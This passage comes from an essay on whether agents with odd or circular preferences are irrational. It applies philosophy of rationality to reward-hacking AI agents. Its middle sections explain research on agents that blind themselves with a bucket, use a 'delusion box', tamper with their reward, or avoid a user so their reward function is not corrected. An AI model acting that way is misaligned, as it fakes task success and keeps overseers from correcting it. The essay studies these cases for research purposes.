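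Either limit means that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which Hume denied. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 1993) argues against the "moderate Humean", who holds that preferences need only be consistent with one another. Mamou quotes Broome's conclusion that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean", where an extreme Humean accepts any pattern of preferences.

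### The Humean answer

James Dreier tried to save the moderate position by asking whether Maurice cares about the relation between mountaineering and the particular alternative of staying at home. If he does, he should be able to say that he would prefer staying at home, having refused Rome, to mountaineering, even though he can never face that choice. His circular preferences then rest on a further preference of his own, and he is rational. He is irrational if he had never noticed the circle, or had noticed it and had nothing to say about it. Dreier thus limits redescription by what the agent cares about, without requiring an outsider to judge whether it is worth caring about.

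Mamou sympathises with the idea but thinks the test picks out the wrong people. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because in Rome she gets homesick knowing she could have stayed at home. Her reasons seem as good as Maurice's, but she may well prefer skiing to any way of staying at home, in which case she fails the test. Alanis is just like Mauricette, except that she would rather stay at home after refusing Rome than go skiing. She passes, though this preference doesn't explain why her preferences are circular. Dreier could test every such preference instead of one, but an agent would then have to work through a long list of impossible choices before she could claim to be rational.

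Mamou's own defence of the moderate Humean starts at an earlier step, the description of the problem. A decision theorist assumes that this description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can assume this of the list of three outcomes or the list of four, but not both. He is irrational if the shorter list is complete, but not if the longer one is. Maurice cannot use the theory to choose between the lists, and Mamou thinks it was never meant for that.

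An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) depends on the same assumption. They told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble. The numbers of deaths are the same in both versions, so the choices look inconsistent. As Mamou points out, the choices are inconsistent only if people care only about the number of deaths and take "saved" to mean the same as "did not die".

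Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory might seem to avoid the problem, because it gives an option the same value however finely one divides it. In that theory, the value of staying at home is an average:

V(home) = P(coward) × V(home, coward) + P(not coward) × V(home, not coward)

Suppose Maurice values Rome at 6, the mountains at 4, and home at 10 if he does not look like a coward and 0 if he does. If he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, home is worth 5, which puts it between Rome and the mountains, and his preferences are not circular. But if the alternative is Rome, staying home cannot make him look like a coward, so home is worth 10. If the alternative is the mountains, staying home does make him look like a coward, so it is worth 0. He then chooses home over Rome, Rome over the mountains, and the mountains over home, all from one fixed set of values. Mamou concludes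 that Jeffrey's theory does not settle whether Maurice is rational.

Mamou admits that critics of Hume could reopen the dispute over how agents ought to describe their choices. He would leave that question to a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet worked out. It would be hard to call this a refutation of Broome, since we still need to know which differences may count.

The circling boat's preferences are consistent without redescribing its outcomes. An agent that prefers more points to fewer has no circular preferences, and its outcomes need to be described only by their total score. For Dreier and Mamou, the agent is rational if it really cares only about points, which is a judgement about how well its choices fit its preferences. Broome's limits allow a harsher judgement. If a difference in points does not make it rational to prefer one outcome to another, the agent ought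 to be indifferent between the lagoon and the finish. That would be a criticism of the goal, but it requires a further argument that points are not worth preferring, which the story of Maurice does not provide.

### The polite guest

Some economists hoped to avoid asking what people care about. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the different meanings of "rational", traces one such attempt to Paul Samuelson. In 1938 he proposed to infer preferences from what people buy, because nobody can observe their reasoning. Rationality in economics has since come to mean something close to consistency. On this approach, an economist could call a shopper irrational from her purchases alone.

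Amartya Sen argued that this cannot be done. In a 1993 example that Mamou retells, a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the one she leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when offered both apples, she politely takes the small one. Her choices form a cycle, but there is nothing wrong with them.

Unlike two statements, the guest's two choices of fruit can be inconsistent only relative to what she was trying to do. She made a mistake if she only wanted the tastiest fruit each time, but not if she also wanted to be polite, and her choices alone do not show which she wanted.

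The best plan in the lagoon is another example. With 1,000 steps available, the boat turns away from the finish 95 times and then heads straight for it. Every turn is correct given the aim of collecting points before time runs out, though someone who saw only the turns might think the boat's goal had changed. Reinforcement learners also take random actions during training. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that these look irrational one at a time but are meant to earn more reward later.

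A defender of utility theory can accept all this, because the theory concerns preferences and the description of the guest's outcomes can include her politeness. But this is reindividuation again, and if the description can include any aim, every list of choices will be rational given some aim. The Humean therefore has to count only the aims that the agent really has. Whether the choices are rational then depends on what the agent wants, which an observer may find hard to establish.

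Under Sen's argument, we therefore can't judge a boat that circles for ever until we specify its aim. Its choices are consistent with the aim of scoring points but not with the aim of finishing, and neither judgement ranks one aim above the other.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

Derek Parfit objects that an aim can itself be irrational. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. His preferences rest on no false belief, so Hume would have no grounds to call them unreasonable. Parfit thinks the man is irrational, because the fact that the agony will fall on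 a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

Parfit argues that reasons usually lie in the thing a person wants, not in her wanting it. Someone reads a book because it is witty, and helps a stranger because the stranger needs help. If nothing about an object makes it worth wanting, a desire for it gives no reason to act. Parfit thinks Hume missed this because Hume took reasoning to be concerned only with truth and falsity, whereas there are also reasons for acting. Parfit uses "irrational" broadly, to mean open to rational criticism, and treats it as a matter of degree.

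Parfit does not think odd desires are irrational, such as liking cold showers or hating the squeak of chalk. He takes from Thomas Nagel the example of wanting there to be parsley on the moon, and calls it an excellent whim. He objects most to concerns that depend on an arbitrary line. One of his characters cares half as much about anything more than a year away, and so would rather have three weeks of pain in 13 months' time than two weeks in 11 months. Another gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but nothing to those a quarter of a mile further away.

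The Tuesday man could use Maurice's defence and say that pain on a Tuesday is a different outcome from pain on a Wednesday. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, examines a milder case of this defence, in which a man called Proximus puts off pains even when the delay makes them worse. Proximus denies that he simply picks the worse pain, because he weighs how bad a pain is against how soon it will come. Anyone who thinks it rational to put himself first cannot object that a pain hurts no less for coming later, because a pain also hurts no less for being somebody else's.

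Most people care about timing too. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it today. He would much rather learn that he had the ten hours, and he expects most of us to agree. If that preference is rational, then mere timing can sometimes matter, and the critic of Proximus has to explain why it may matter in the hospital case but not in Proximus's. The discount factor in the standard model of an environment raises the same question, since it makes later points count for less.

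### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

A Humean can find fault with Parfit's man without judging his desire. Parfit says the man cares about pain in the normal way while it is Tuesday. Suppose a clinic has booked him for the mild operation on Wednesday. On Monday he would pay $10 to have the agonising one on Tuesday instead. On Tuesday morning he would pay another $10 to switch back to the mild one. He ends up with his original booking and $20 less. His preferences are inconsistent over time, because what he wants on Monday conflicts with what he wants on Tuesday.

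Sharon Street, who defends Future Tuesday Indifference, does not think this version of the case shows much. Richard Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), summarises her argument. If the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict, almost as if a new agent took over his body every Tuesday. Street therefore imagines a man called Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. She asks us to picture him in detail on the operating table, where he feels the pain but does not mind it, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. Once we see how little he suffers, his choice to have the pain on a Tuesday no longer looks so mad.

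Chappell answers that Street has changed the example. If Indy were in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one day that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. His preference follows a real difference in how the pain feels, which is an ordinary thing to care about. To test for indifference based on the day itself, Chappell offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will ensure that he fully experiences the Tuesday suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday. Choosing Wednesday would show that Indy was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday seems as irrational as Parfit said.

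This is a good reply to the claim that Indy shows Tuesday indifference to be reasonable. It is a weaker argument that the indifference is irrational, because its last step relies on an intuition, as Chappell acknowledges. A Humean who does not share that intuition can answer that the man is very strange but has made no mistake.

Only one of Parfit's two complaints seems to apply to an agent that circles a lagoon for points. The agent draws no arbitrary line, since it values a point from the lagoon exactly as much as a point from the race. An agent that refused a point only because somebody had called its source a bug would be closer to the man with the one-mile limit, unless it had some further reason to care about bugs. But Parfit also objects to wanting something that is in no respect worth wanting. He says it may be irrational to want to stay down a cave longer than anyone else, and wanting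 to circle a lagoon for ever seems similar.

If the points bring no pleasure and lead to nothing, then on Parfit's view the agent has no reason to make collecting them its goal, however well it calculates. This criticism would not apply to a person who enjoyed circling, because Parfit exempts physical pleasures and pains from rational criticism. A person who hated to leave a target standing might also have some reason to circle, since Parfit allows that someone with an irrational dread of small rooms has a reason to leave them because she so dislikes being inside. Street's approach is more charitable to the circling agent, because on it we try to imagine in detail what the points are like for the agent before deciding that it has gone wrong.

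### Asking the agent

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that behaviour is irrational for someone if she would want to change it once someone explained the analysis to her. The explanation gives her no new facts about the world and only shows her what her choices imply. Some people who make the choices in Allais's example with $2,400 and $2,500 are uncomfortable when they learn that no utility function fits both, and they change one. Others understand the proof and keep their choices. By this test, the same pair of choices is irrational for the first group and rational for the second.

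Suppose we explain the lagoon to an agent that wants only points. At 10 points a lap with no risk of interruption, circling is worth more than racing, although the boat is on fire and will never win. The agent can accept all of this and keep circling, so the test counts its behaviour as rational. At 5 points a lap, the same agent would want to head for the finish as soon as it saw the figures, so its circling would be irrational.

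Another player sat down to win the race but has spent ten minutes chasing targets because the score kept going up. When somebody reminds her that a boat has to cross the finish line to win, she turns round at once. Her circling was irrational, although her boat followed the same course as the points-seeker's. If she had thought that the highest score won the race, she would have been mistaken but not irrational, and she would have needed a new fact rather than an analysis.

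In all of these cases, the test measures the agent's reasoning against what the agent wants, so an agent can pass with a worthless goal that it is happy to keep. Parfit would say that this is what is wrong with the test. His Tuesday man already knows the facts and thinks clearly, so on Monday an explanation would not change his choice and he passes. On Tuesday, with the surgeon waiting, he would badly want to change it, so the result awkwardly depends on the day he is tested.

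The test also has a problem with agents that cannot follow an explanation. No analysis would make the sphex wasp want to change its routine, but that does not make the wasp rational. The natural fix is to apply the test only to agents that can understand the explanation. Even then, the result may depend on who gives it, since a persuasive critic might talk someone out of a good choice.

The repaired test cannot be applied to the Q\*bert network, because nobody can show the network an analysis of its play. The Freiburg group could have retrained it with a different reward and got a network that finished its pyramids, but this would not show that the old one had wanted to change. The score maximiser that hears the explanation and keeps playing the same way is an imaginary agent with a known desire for points, and whether a trained program has any such desire is a separate question.

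## What, if anything, the agent is maximising

The same exploit can be a good choice for one agent and a bad one for another, depending on what each values. We can compare two such agents in a small simulated garden, one of a set of test problems for learning programs in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The agent moves one square at a time across a grid and waters a tomato plant by walking onto its square. At each step, every watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out. The agent earns reward for each tomato that looks watered.

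One square of the garden contains a bucket. When the agent steps there, the bucket covers its head and it can't see any dry tomatoes, so it collects the full reward while the plants wither. A second score, which the agent never sees, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket, so they earned high rewards in the garden but did badly on the hidden score. The team did not blame the programs, which nobody had designed for this problem. They asked how an agent is supposed to know that the bucket is not an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once.

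Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten plants and a diligent agent visits them in rotation, one per step. A plant it visited *k* steps ago is still wet with probability 0.97ᵏ. Summing over the ten plants gives an average of about 8.75 wet plants at any moment. Another agent starts with ten wet plants and spends 100 steps in the bucket. It sees ten wet plants throughout, but on average only about 3.2 are wet, and by the end probably none are.

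| Plan | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered |
|---|---|---|
| Walk the rounds | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Stand in the bucket | 10 | 3.2 |

An agent should stand in the bucket if it cares about how the tomatoes look to it, but go round watering them if it cares about the tomatoes themselves. Two agents that differ in this way can agree about everything that happens in the garden without either making a mistake.

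### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave a general version of the bucket, which they called the delusion box. It sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. One part of each action acts on the world, and the other is a small program for the box, which can change any observation before it reaches the agent. If the agent leaves the box alone, observations pass through unchanged.

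Ring and Orseau imagine an idealised reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. It doesn't know at first whether its environment contains a delusion box, but it can find out by exploring. Let P be its credence that there is one, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects from ordinary work, on a scale from 0 to 1. If there is a box, the agent can set its own reward to 1 for ever, so a plan to use the box is worth at least P. Ring and Orseau are generous to the alternative and suppose that, if there is no box, ordinary work earns the maximum. Ordinary work is then worth at most

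P × *r̄* + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − *r̄*)

The agent will use the box once P > 1/(2 − *r̄*). In the garden, walking the rounds earns 0.875 of the maximum, so an agent that is more than about 89 percent sure of the box will use it. If ordinary work earned only half the maximum, 67 percent would be enough. The agent may well switch at a lower probability, because the comparison favours ordinary work.

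Ring and Orseau describe their reasoning as arguments rather than rigorous proofs. They say that from the agent's perspective "it is just doing its job". They also compare its use of the box with human drug use, but note that the agent, unlike an addict, keeps its ability to reason and learn about the world. It changes only the part of its observations that carries the reward.

The agent doesn't have to be idle, either. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can overwrite the agent's program. Under some simplifying conditions, an ideal reinforcement learner with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It already has the maximum reward, and only damage to itself can reduce that reward. So an agent in the bucket would have a reason to keep people from removing the bucket.

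### Tomatoes, or the sight of tomatoes

Whether an agent with a goal in the world would use a delusion box depends on how its designer writes the goal. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal. Because they define the goal in terms of what the agent observes, this agent also uses the box, to show itself the observations that count as success. An agent whose goal is to predict its observations correctly will use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason not to rely on the box, because the box keeps it from learning about the world.

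Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy. His agent first uses its experience to work out a model of the environment, and then calculates utility from the state of the model instead of from what it sees:

u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × u(*h*, *z*)

Here *h* is the history of everything the agent has observed and done, *q* is the model that best explains that history, and *z* is one way the hidden parts of the world might have developed. The agent adds up the utilities of all these possible developments, weighted by their probabilities.

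Suppose a Hibbard-style gardener cares about the number of wet tomatoes and has spent 20 steps in the bucket. It sees ten wet tomatoes, but its history includes its own step into the bucket, and its model predicts that the view from there will be the same whether or not the plants are dry. It therefore uses the drying rate to estimate how many are wet. Each plant is still wet with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54, so the agent expects about 5.4 wet tomatoes and has a good reason to leave the bucket.

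Hibbard arrived at the idea by thinking about his dogs. He could not see them as he wrote, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs and not about the sight of them, he has a motive to avoid delusions about how they are doing.

A drawback of Hibbard's proposal is that the designer has to write the utility function before anyone knows which part of the agent's learned model will stand for a tomato. She has to supply a description or some pictures and rely on the agent to find something that matches, and it may find nothing. Hibbard also gives only examples, not a general proof, to support his claim.

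Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, later worked out when a version of this remedy succeeds. In their version, a reward function bases the agent's reward on its beliefs. The function must interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent may gain by getting into a state of belief that the function misinterprets. The agent's observations must also reveal, at least some of the time, how the task is going. A gardener that had been in the bucket since its first step would not meet this condition, because it could not know much about the tomatoes.

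### Rewriting the reward

The bucket corrupts the information that goes into the reward calculation, but a more capable agent might change the calculation itself. Everitt and colleagues call both reward tampering. They do not count cases like the CoastRunners boat, which collected points from a badly chosen reward without interfering with the calculation or its inputs.

In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. They draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can gain by altering its reward function only if a path of arrows runs from its actions through that function to its reward. Even then, the diagram alone can't show that it would gain.

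Everitt and colleagues' main example is another grid, with rocks, diamonds, a goal area and a human user. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, its reward function is corrected. The agent can also walk onto two special squares that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between +1 and −1. Everitt and colleagues compare the best behaviour under four ways of choosing actions.

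| How the agent chooses | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both payments to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| It judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It judges the future by its present reward function, and plans as if that function will never change | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |
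| It cares about what the user intends, and treats the correction as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

All four agents do the best they can by their own objective, so we can't identify an irrational one by looking for planning errors. The agent that avoids the user is the most uncomfortable case, since it protects a reward function that its designers would call a mistake. But people reason the same way. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, explains that he avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because the drug would change his motives. He would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. The agent likewise avoids a correction that would stop it from collecting rocks. If we call Hibbard sensible and the agent stubborn, we are judging what they care about.

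### What the reward was for

An agent could also care about what its designer wanted and treat the reward she wrote as a clue. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed a method for building such agents in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Ordinarily, a designer starts with an aim and writes a reward that she hopes will serve it. The method works backwards from the reward she wrote to the aims she might have had:

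P(aim | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | aim) × P(aim)

To use this formula, the agent needs an assumption about how designers write rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes a designer is likely to choose a reward if it leads to behaviour that serves her true aim in the training environment. The method doesn't assume that the reward will work in other environments.

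Suppose a designer tests her gardening agent in a garden without a bucket, where the agent can only make tomatoes look watered by watering them. A reward for tomatoes that look watered works equally well whether she wants them watered or only wants them to look watered. She is just as likely to state this reward under either aim, so the agent can't infer her aim from it. When the agent later finds a bucket, it has to rely on what it already believes about people and gardens to judge which she wants.

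In the original test, a designer called Alice programs a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Her training map has no lava, so her reward doesn't need to account for it. The researchers then put Rob on a map with lava. An ordinary reward maximiser would follow Alice's reward literally, but an agent that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously avoided the lava. It did so even when Alice had included no indicator for lava and the agent had to work from raw observations.

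Now suppose that an agent of this kind discovers an exploit in a game. It gives a credence of 0.2 to the possibility that its designer wants points for their own sake, in which case the exploit is worth 10. Otherwise the exploit is worth −5. Leaving it alone is worth 0. The expected utility of the exploit is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2

The agent should therefore decline the exploit, because it is a bad bet given the agent's own credence and utilities. The agent is not declining out of obedience, and it gives up no utility by doing so. The exploit would be worthwhile only if the agent's credence were above one third.

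What people call the exploit matters to this agent, though not to one that cares only about points. If the designer says that it is a bug, the agent's credence might drop to 0.05 and the expected utility to −4.25. If she says that she is testing how well the algorithm can optimise and doesn't care how it scores, the credence might rise to 0.9 and the expected utility to 8.5. One premise of the relabelling argument for exploits was that the label didn't affect any probability or reward. Here the label is evidence about what the designer wants, so a rational agent has to take it into account.

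The agent might also ask the designer whether she approves of the exploit. If her answer would be decisive, the agent would use the exploit in the 20 percent of cases where she approves and leave it alone in the rest. That plan has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent should ask if doing so lowers its utility by no more than 2. When the intention is unclear, asking a human for clarification is part of the approach Leike and colleagues describe.

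Some versions of inverse reward design are more cautious than expected utility requires. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one that chooses the plan with the best worst case. With a credence of 0.4, the exploit has an expected utility of +1, but a worst-case planner refuses it because it might be worth −5. The planner's designer may prefer that caution, but the calculation above doesn't justify it.

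The agent never observes the true aim, so experience alone can't correct a bad assumption about how designers choose rewards. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to supply this assumption herself. Another difficulty is that an agent that avoids anything its designer may not have foreseen would also miss good solutions such as the sprinkler. Leike and colleagues think more research is needed on policies that are cautious without missing such solutions.

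### A network that reward has shaped

All the agents so far have some goal. A trained program may not, though it is easy to assume that its goal is reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning describes such a program as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes this passage and also discusses the "reward hypothesis", the idea that we can think of any goal as maximising a total reward.

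The hypothesis concerns which goals a designer can express as a reward, and it holds only under certain conditions. Abel and colleagues report a proof that an ordinary reward function can capture someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about timing. Someone who cannot compare a walk on the beach with a breakfast violates the first axiom. Even if a designer's goal satisfies all five axioms and she writes the perfect reward, the program she trains may not adopt that reward as its goal.

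The researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that we shouldn't expect a trained agent to maximise reward. When an action leads to more reward than usual, a training algorithm such as A2C adjusts the network to make that action more likely in similar situations. Turner compares reward to a chisel because it shapes the network in this way. The algorithm uses the reward to make the adjustment, but the network doesn't have to receive or represent it, and there is no general reason to expect the network to want more of it.

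On this view, what the network ends up doing depends on what happened in training. A2C tries random moves, and some of them took the agent into the bucket, so training strengthened its tendency to go there. If the agent had never entered the bucket, nothing would have strengthened that tendency, and it might have kept walking the rounds forever without using the bucket. Turner's claim is about what training produces by default, so it is compatible with some networks coming to care about reward.

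Human evolution is a common analogy. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and so gave us a desire for sex and a fondness for children, but few people want to have as many descendants as possible. Many use contraception, knowing full well that it reduces the number they will have. A couple who want sex but not a baby are choosing a good means to their ends, even though an observer who thought humans were built to maximise descendants might see contraception as a malfunction or an exploit.

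In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed how a trained network can acquire the wrong goal. Their agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over the obstacles skilfully. When they placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent went for it more reliably.

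The reward in CoinRun was given for reaching the coin, which was what the designers wanted, so it was not faulty. An agent that valued reward and knew where it came from would have gone to the coin. The trained agent either valued something else, such as getting to the end of the level, or had only a habit of moving right.

These possibilities lead to different verdicts. If the agent wants to reach the end of the level, ignoring the coin is rational, just as contraception is for the couple. If it has only a habit, it has no goal for its actions to serve well or badly. A long table that lists a move for every possible screen might contain the moves that lead to the bucket, but it would be odd to call the table rational or irrational for that. We could still invent a utility function that fits the moves, as we could for the wasp, but this function would play no part in producing them. We can,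 however, grade the table by somebody else's standard, as Russell and Norvig do when they apply a designer's performance measure.

Even in the garden, it isn't obvious which description fits. Rainbow and A2C both ended up in the bucket, but they choose actions differently. Rainbow estimates how much reward each action will lead to and generally picks the one with the highest estimate, which sounds like wanting reward. A2C learns tendencies to act and uses its estimates of reward to adjust them.

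### Why a planner might seek reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would interfere with its reward. Cohen explained their central thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. We point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to an agent as its reward. The agent then learns which actions increase the number.

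The box removes the usual problem of specifying what we want, since we assume its number is always right. But if the camera has always had a clear view of the box, the agent can't tell from its past rewards whether they equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. These two explanations differ on what reward the agent would get if it held a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

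Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a good planner would want to know. Testing the idea costs little, and if the camera is what counts, the agent can have the maximum reward from then on. Suppose an agent in the garden has never used the bucket. A ten-step test would cost it about 100 points if the bucket turned out to earn nothing, because the plants would dry out in the meantime. If the bucket does work, it adds 1.25 points a step, or 1,250 over the next 1,000 steps. The test is worthwhile if

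P × 1,250 > (1 − P) × 100

which is true for any credence above about 7 percent. The agent doesn't need to stumble into the bucket, as A2C did, because it can work out that the bucket is worth a try.

The argument works only if the agent can think of both explanations and does not start out strongly biased towards the one its designers prefer. Testing must also take little effort, and the agent must be able to interfere. Most importantly, the agent must choose its actions by predicting reward and picking the plan that yields the most. Cohen defines reinforcement learning as the problem of building a program that does this.

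Turner objects to that last assumption. If training produces a network that cares about tomatoes, it could understand that the bucket would increase its reward and still have no reason to step into it. The contraception analogy supports him to the extent that training a network resembles evolution. But evolution could not give our ancestors an explicit prediction of their number of descendants to plan with, whereas engineers can build a program that predicts reward and searches for plans that increase it. Cohen's argument seems right for such a program. To apply it to a network that has only learned tendencies, one would have to show that those tendencies amount to a search for reward.

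### False beliefs about a sound game

An agent can also go wrong by having false beliefs, whatever it wants, and some apparent exploits happen this way. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described one in *World Models* (2018). They used a task based on the shooting game Doom, in which the player moves left and right to dodge fireballs from monsters across the room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded random play and trained a neural network on it to predict what the game would do next. Then they trained a controller entirely inside the network's predictions instead of the real game.

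In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the imaginary monsters from shooting, and others that made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither works in the real Doom. When the researchers removed almost all randomness from the predictions, a controller survived for roughly 2,100 steps in the imaginary game but only about 190 in the real one, slightly fewer than a player moving at random.

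Ha and Schmidhuber solved this by making the model's predictions more random, which left the controller uncertain about the game and unable to depend on the model's errors. At a better level of randomness, the controller's score in the imaginary game fell to about 900, but its score in the real game rose to about 1,100. Uncertainty about the designer's aim protects an agent from relying on a flaw in the reward in much the same way.

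Although the agent in the bucket and the Doom controller both appear to exploit a fault, only the controller is making a mistake by Hume's standard if the agent in the bucket wants reward. The bucket does increase the agent's reward, so an agent that steps into it to get more reward has a true belief about a faulty environment. The Doom controller's game works properly, but the controller acts on a false picture of it. In Hibbard's simpler example of this error, he mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

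A behaviour that works in one environment can rest on a false assumption in another. The simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground relied on a real property of the simulator. If its designer put the same program into a real robot and it fell over, the program would be relying on a false assumption about the floor. Whether that made it irrational would depend on the standard. Russell and Norvig judge an agent by the evidence it has, and a program that has run only in the simulator has no evidence about real floors, so by their standard it would not be irrational. On a stricter standard, it would be irrational because a better action was available.

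### Measuring the shortfall

A recent attempt to measure the rationality of learning agents takes the stricter view. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), start from the value of an action. Q(*s*, *a*) is the most reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. If *a°* is the best action available, the "rational value loss" of taking *a* instead is

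loss = Q(*s*, *a°*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

An action with no loss is perfectly rational. For the walker, taking the umbrella was worth 5 and leaving it was worth 4, so leaving it has a loss of 1. Suppose she left it because a normally reliable forecast wrongly put the chance of rain at 10 percent. Given that belief, leaving it was worth 9, and she reasoned correctly. Qian and colleagues would still record a loss of 1, because they use the true values. They acknowledge that other theories judge an agent relative to its beliefs, but argue that a measure of behaviour is more practical when training is mostly a black box.

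The agent's "rational value risk" is the sum of its expected losses over a whole run. Qian and colleagues define the rational risk gap as the difference between this figure in deployment and its average in training. They prove an upper limit on the gap and trace it both to change in the environment between training and deployment and to the learning algorithm's limited ability to generalise. They note that a policy trained in a simulator may fit the simulator's quirks instead of learning principles that hold elsewhere, which happened to the Doom controller.

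The theory was tested on two simple games, Taxi and Cliff Walking. During training, the environment replaced the agent's move with a random one up to 70 percent of the time, but never in deployment. The gap grew as random moves became more frequent in training. A standard technique that penalises large numbers in the network reduced the gap from 35.3 to 15.1 in Taxi and from 206.7 to 150.1 in Cliff Walking. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the unpenalised Taxi result had a high standard deviation of 22.9.

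Someone has to choose what to maximise before the measure can show how far an agent falls short of the maximum. If we use the reward in the tomato garden, the agent in the bucket does well, and the one that walks the rounds loses value by staying out of the bucket. If we use the hidden score, the results are reversed.

Qian and colleagues consider the possibility that the reward in deployment differs from the reward in training. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a run lasts H steps, and the two rewards never differ by more than φ, the upper limit on the gap grows by H(H + 1)φ. But the total loss over a run can't exceed H(H + 1)/2, so the limit is uninformative once φ reaches 0.5. In the bucket example, the difference is 1, because a garden of dead plants earns the full reward of 1 when the designer would have given it 0.

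## Whether an observer can tell odd aims from irrationality

When AlphaGo played a stone on the fifth line for move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, people who knew Go well suspected a mistake. According to *What was so great about move 37*, an online essay, the professional commentator Michael Redmond put the stone on his display board and then moved it because he assumed the person entering the moves had misclicked. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the game to colleagues in DeepMind's London office, stopped talking for a moment. One of them, Marc Lanctot, told Dharna and colleagues that they spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan could be. Gigaom, a technology site, reported an estimate that a human would have played the move one time in 10,000. Lee later called it "creative and beautiful".

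WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that AlphaGo did blunder two games later, in its reply to Lee's 78th move. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the program had estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. In the fifth game AlphaGo made another strange early move and won. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) says that the move looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea.

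Everyone knew that DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to win, so they only had to judge whether a move helped it win. Someone watching a boat circle a lagoon has to infer both its goal and how well it is pursuing that goal from its laps alone.

### One record, several unknowns

*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains that economists treat a choice as the joint result of preferences, beliefs and physical constraints. An observer sees the choice and has to guess at the rest. In an example from *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent moves from place A to place B. It may like B, dislike A, or have mistaken B for somewhere else.

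A single act is also weak evidence of skill. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet about $10,000 to win only $100. Noam Brown, who led the team behind it, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that strong players had long ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players. The strong players took the idea seriously only after Libratus beat them with it.

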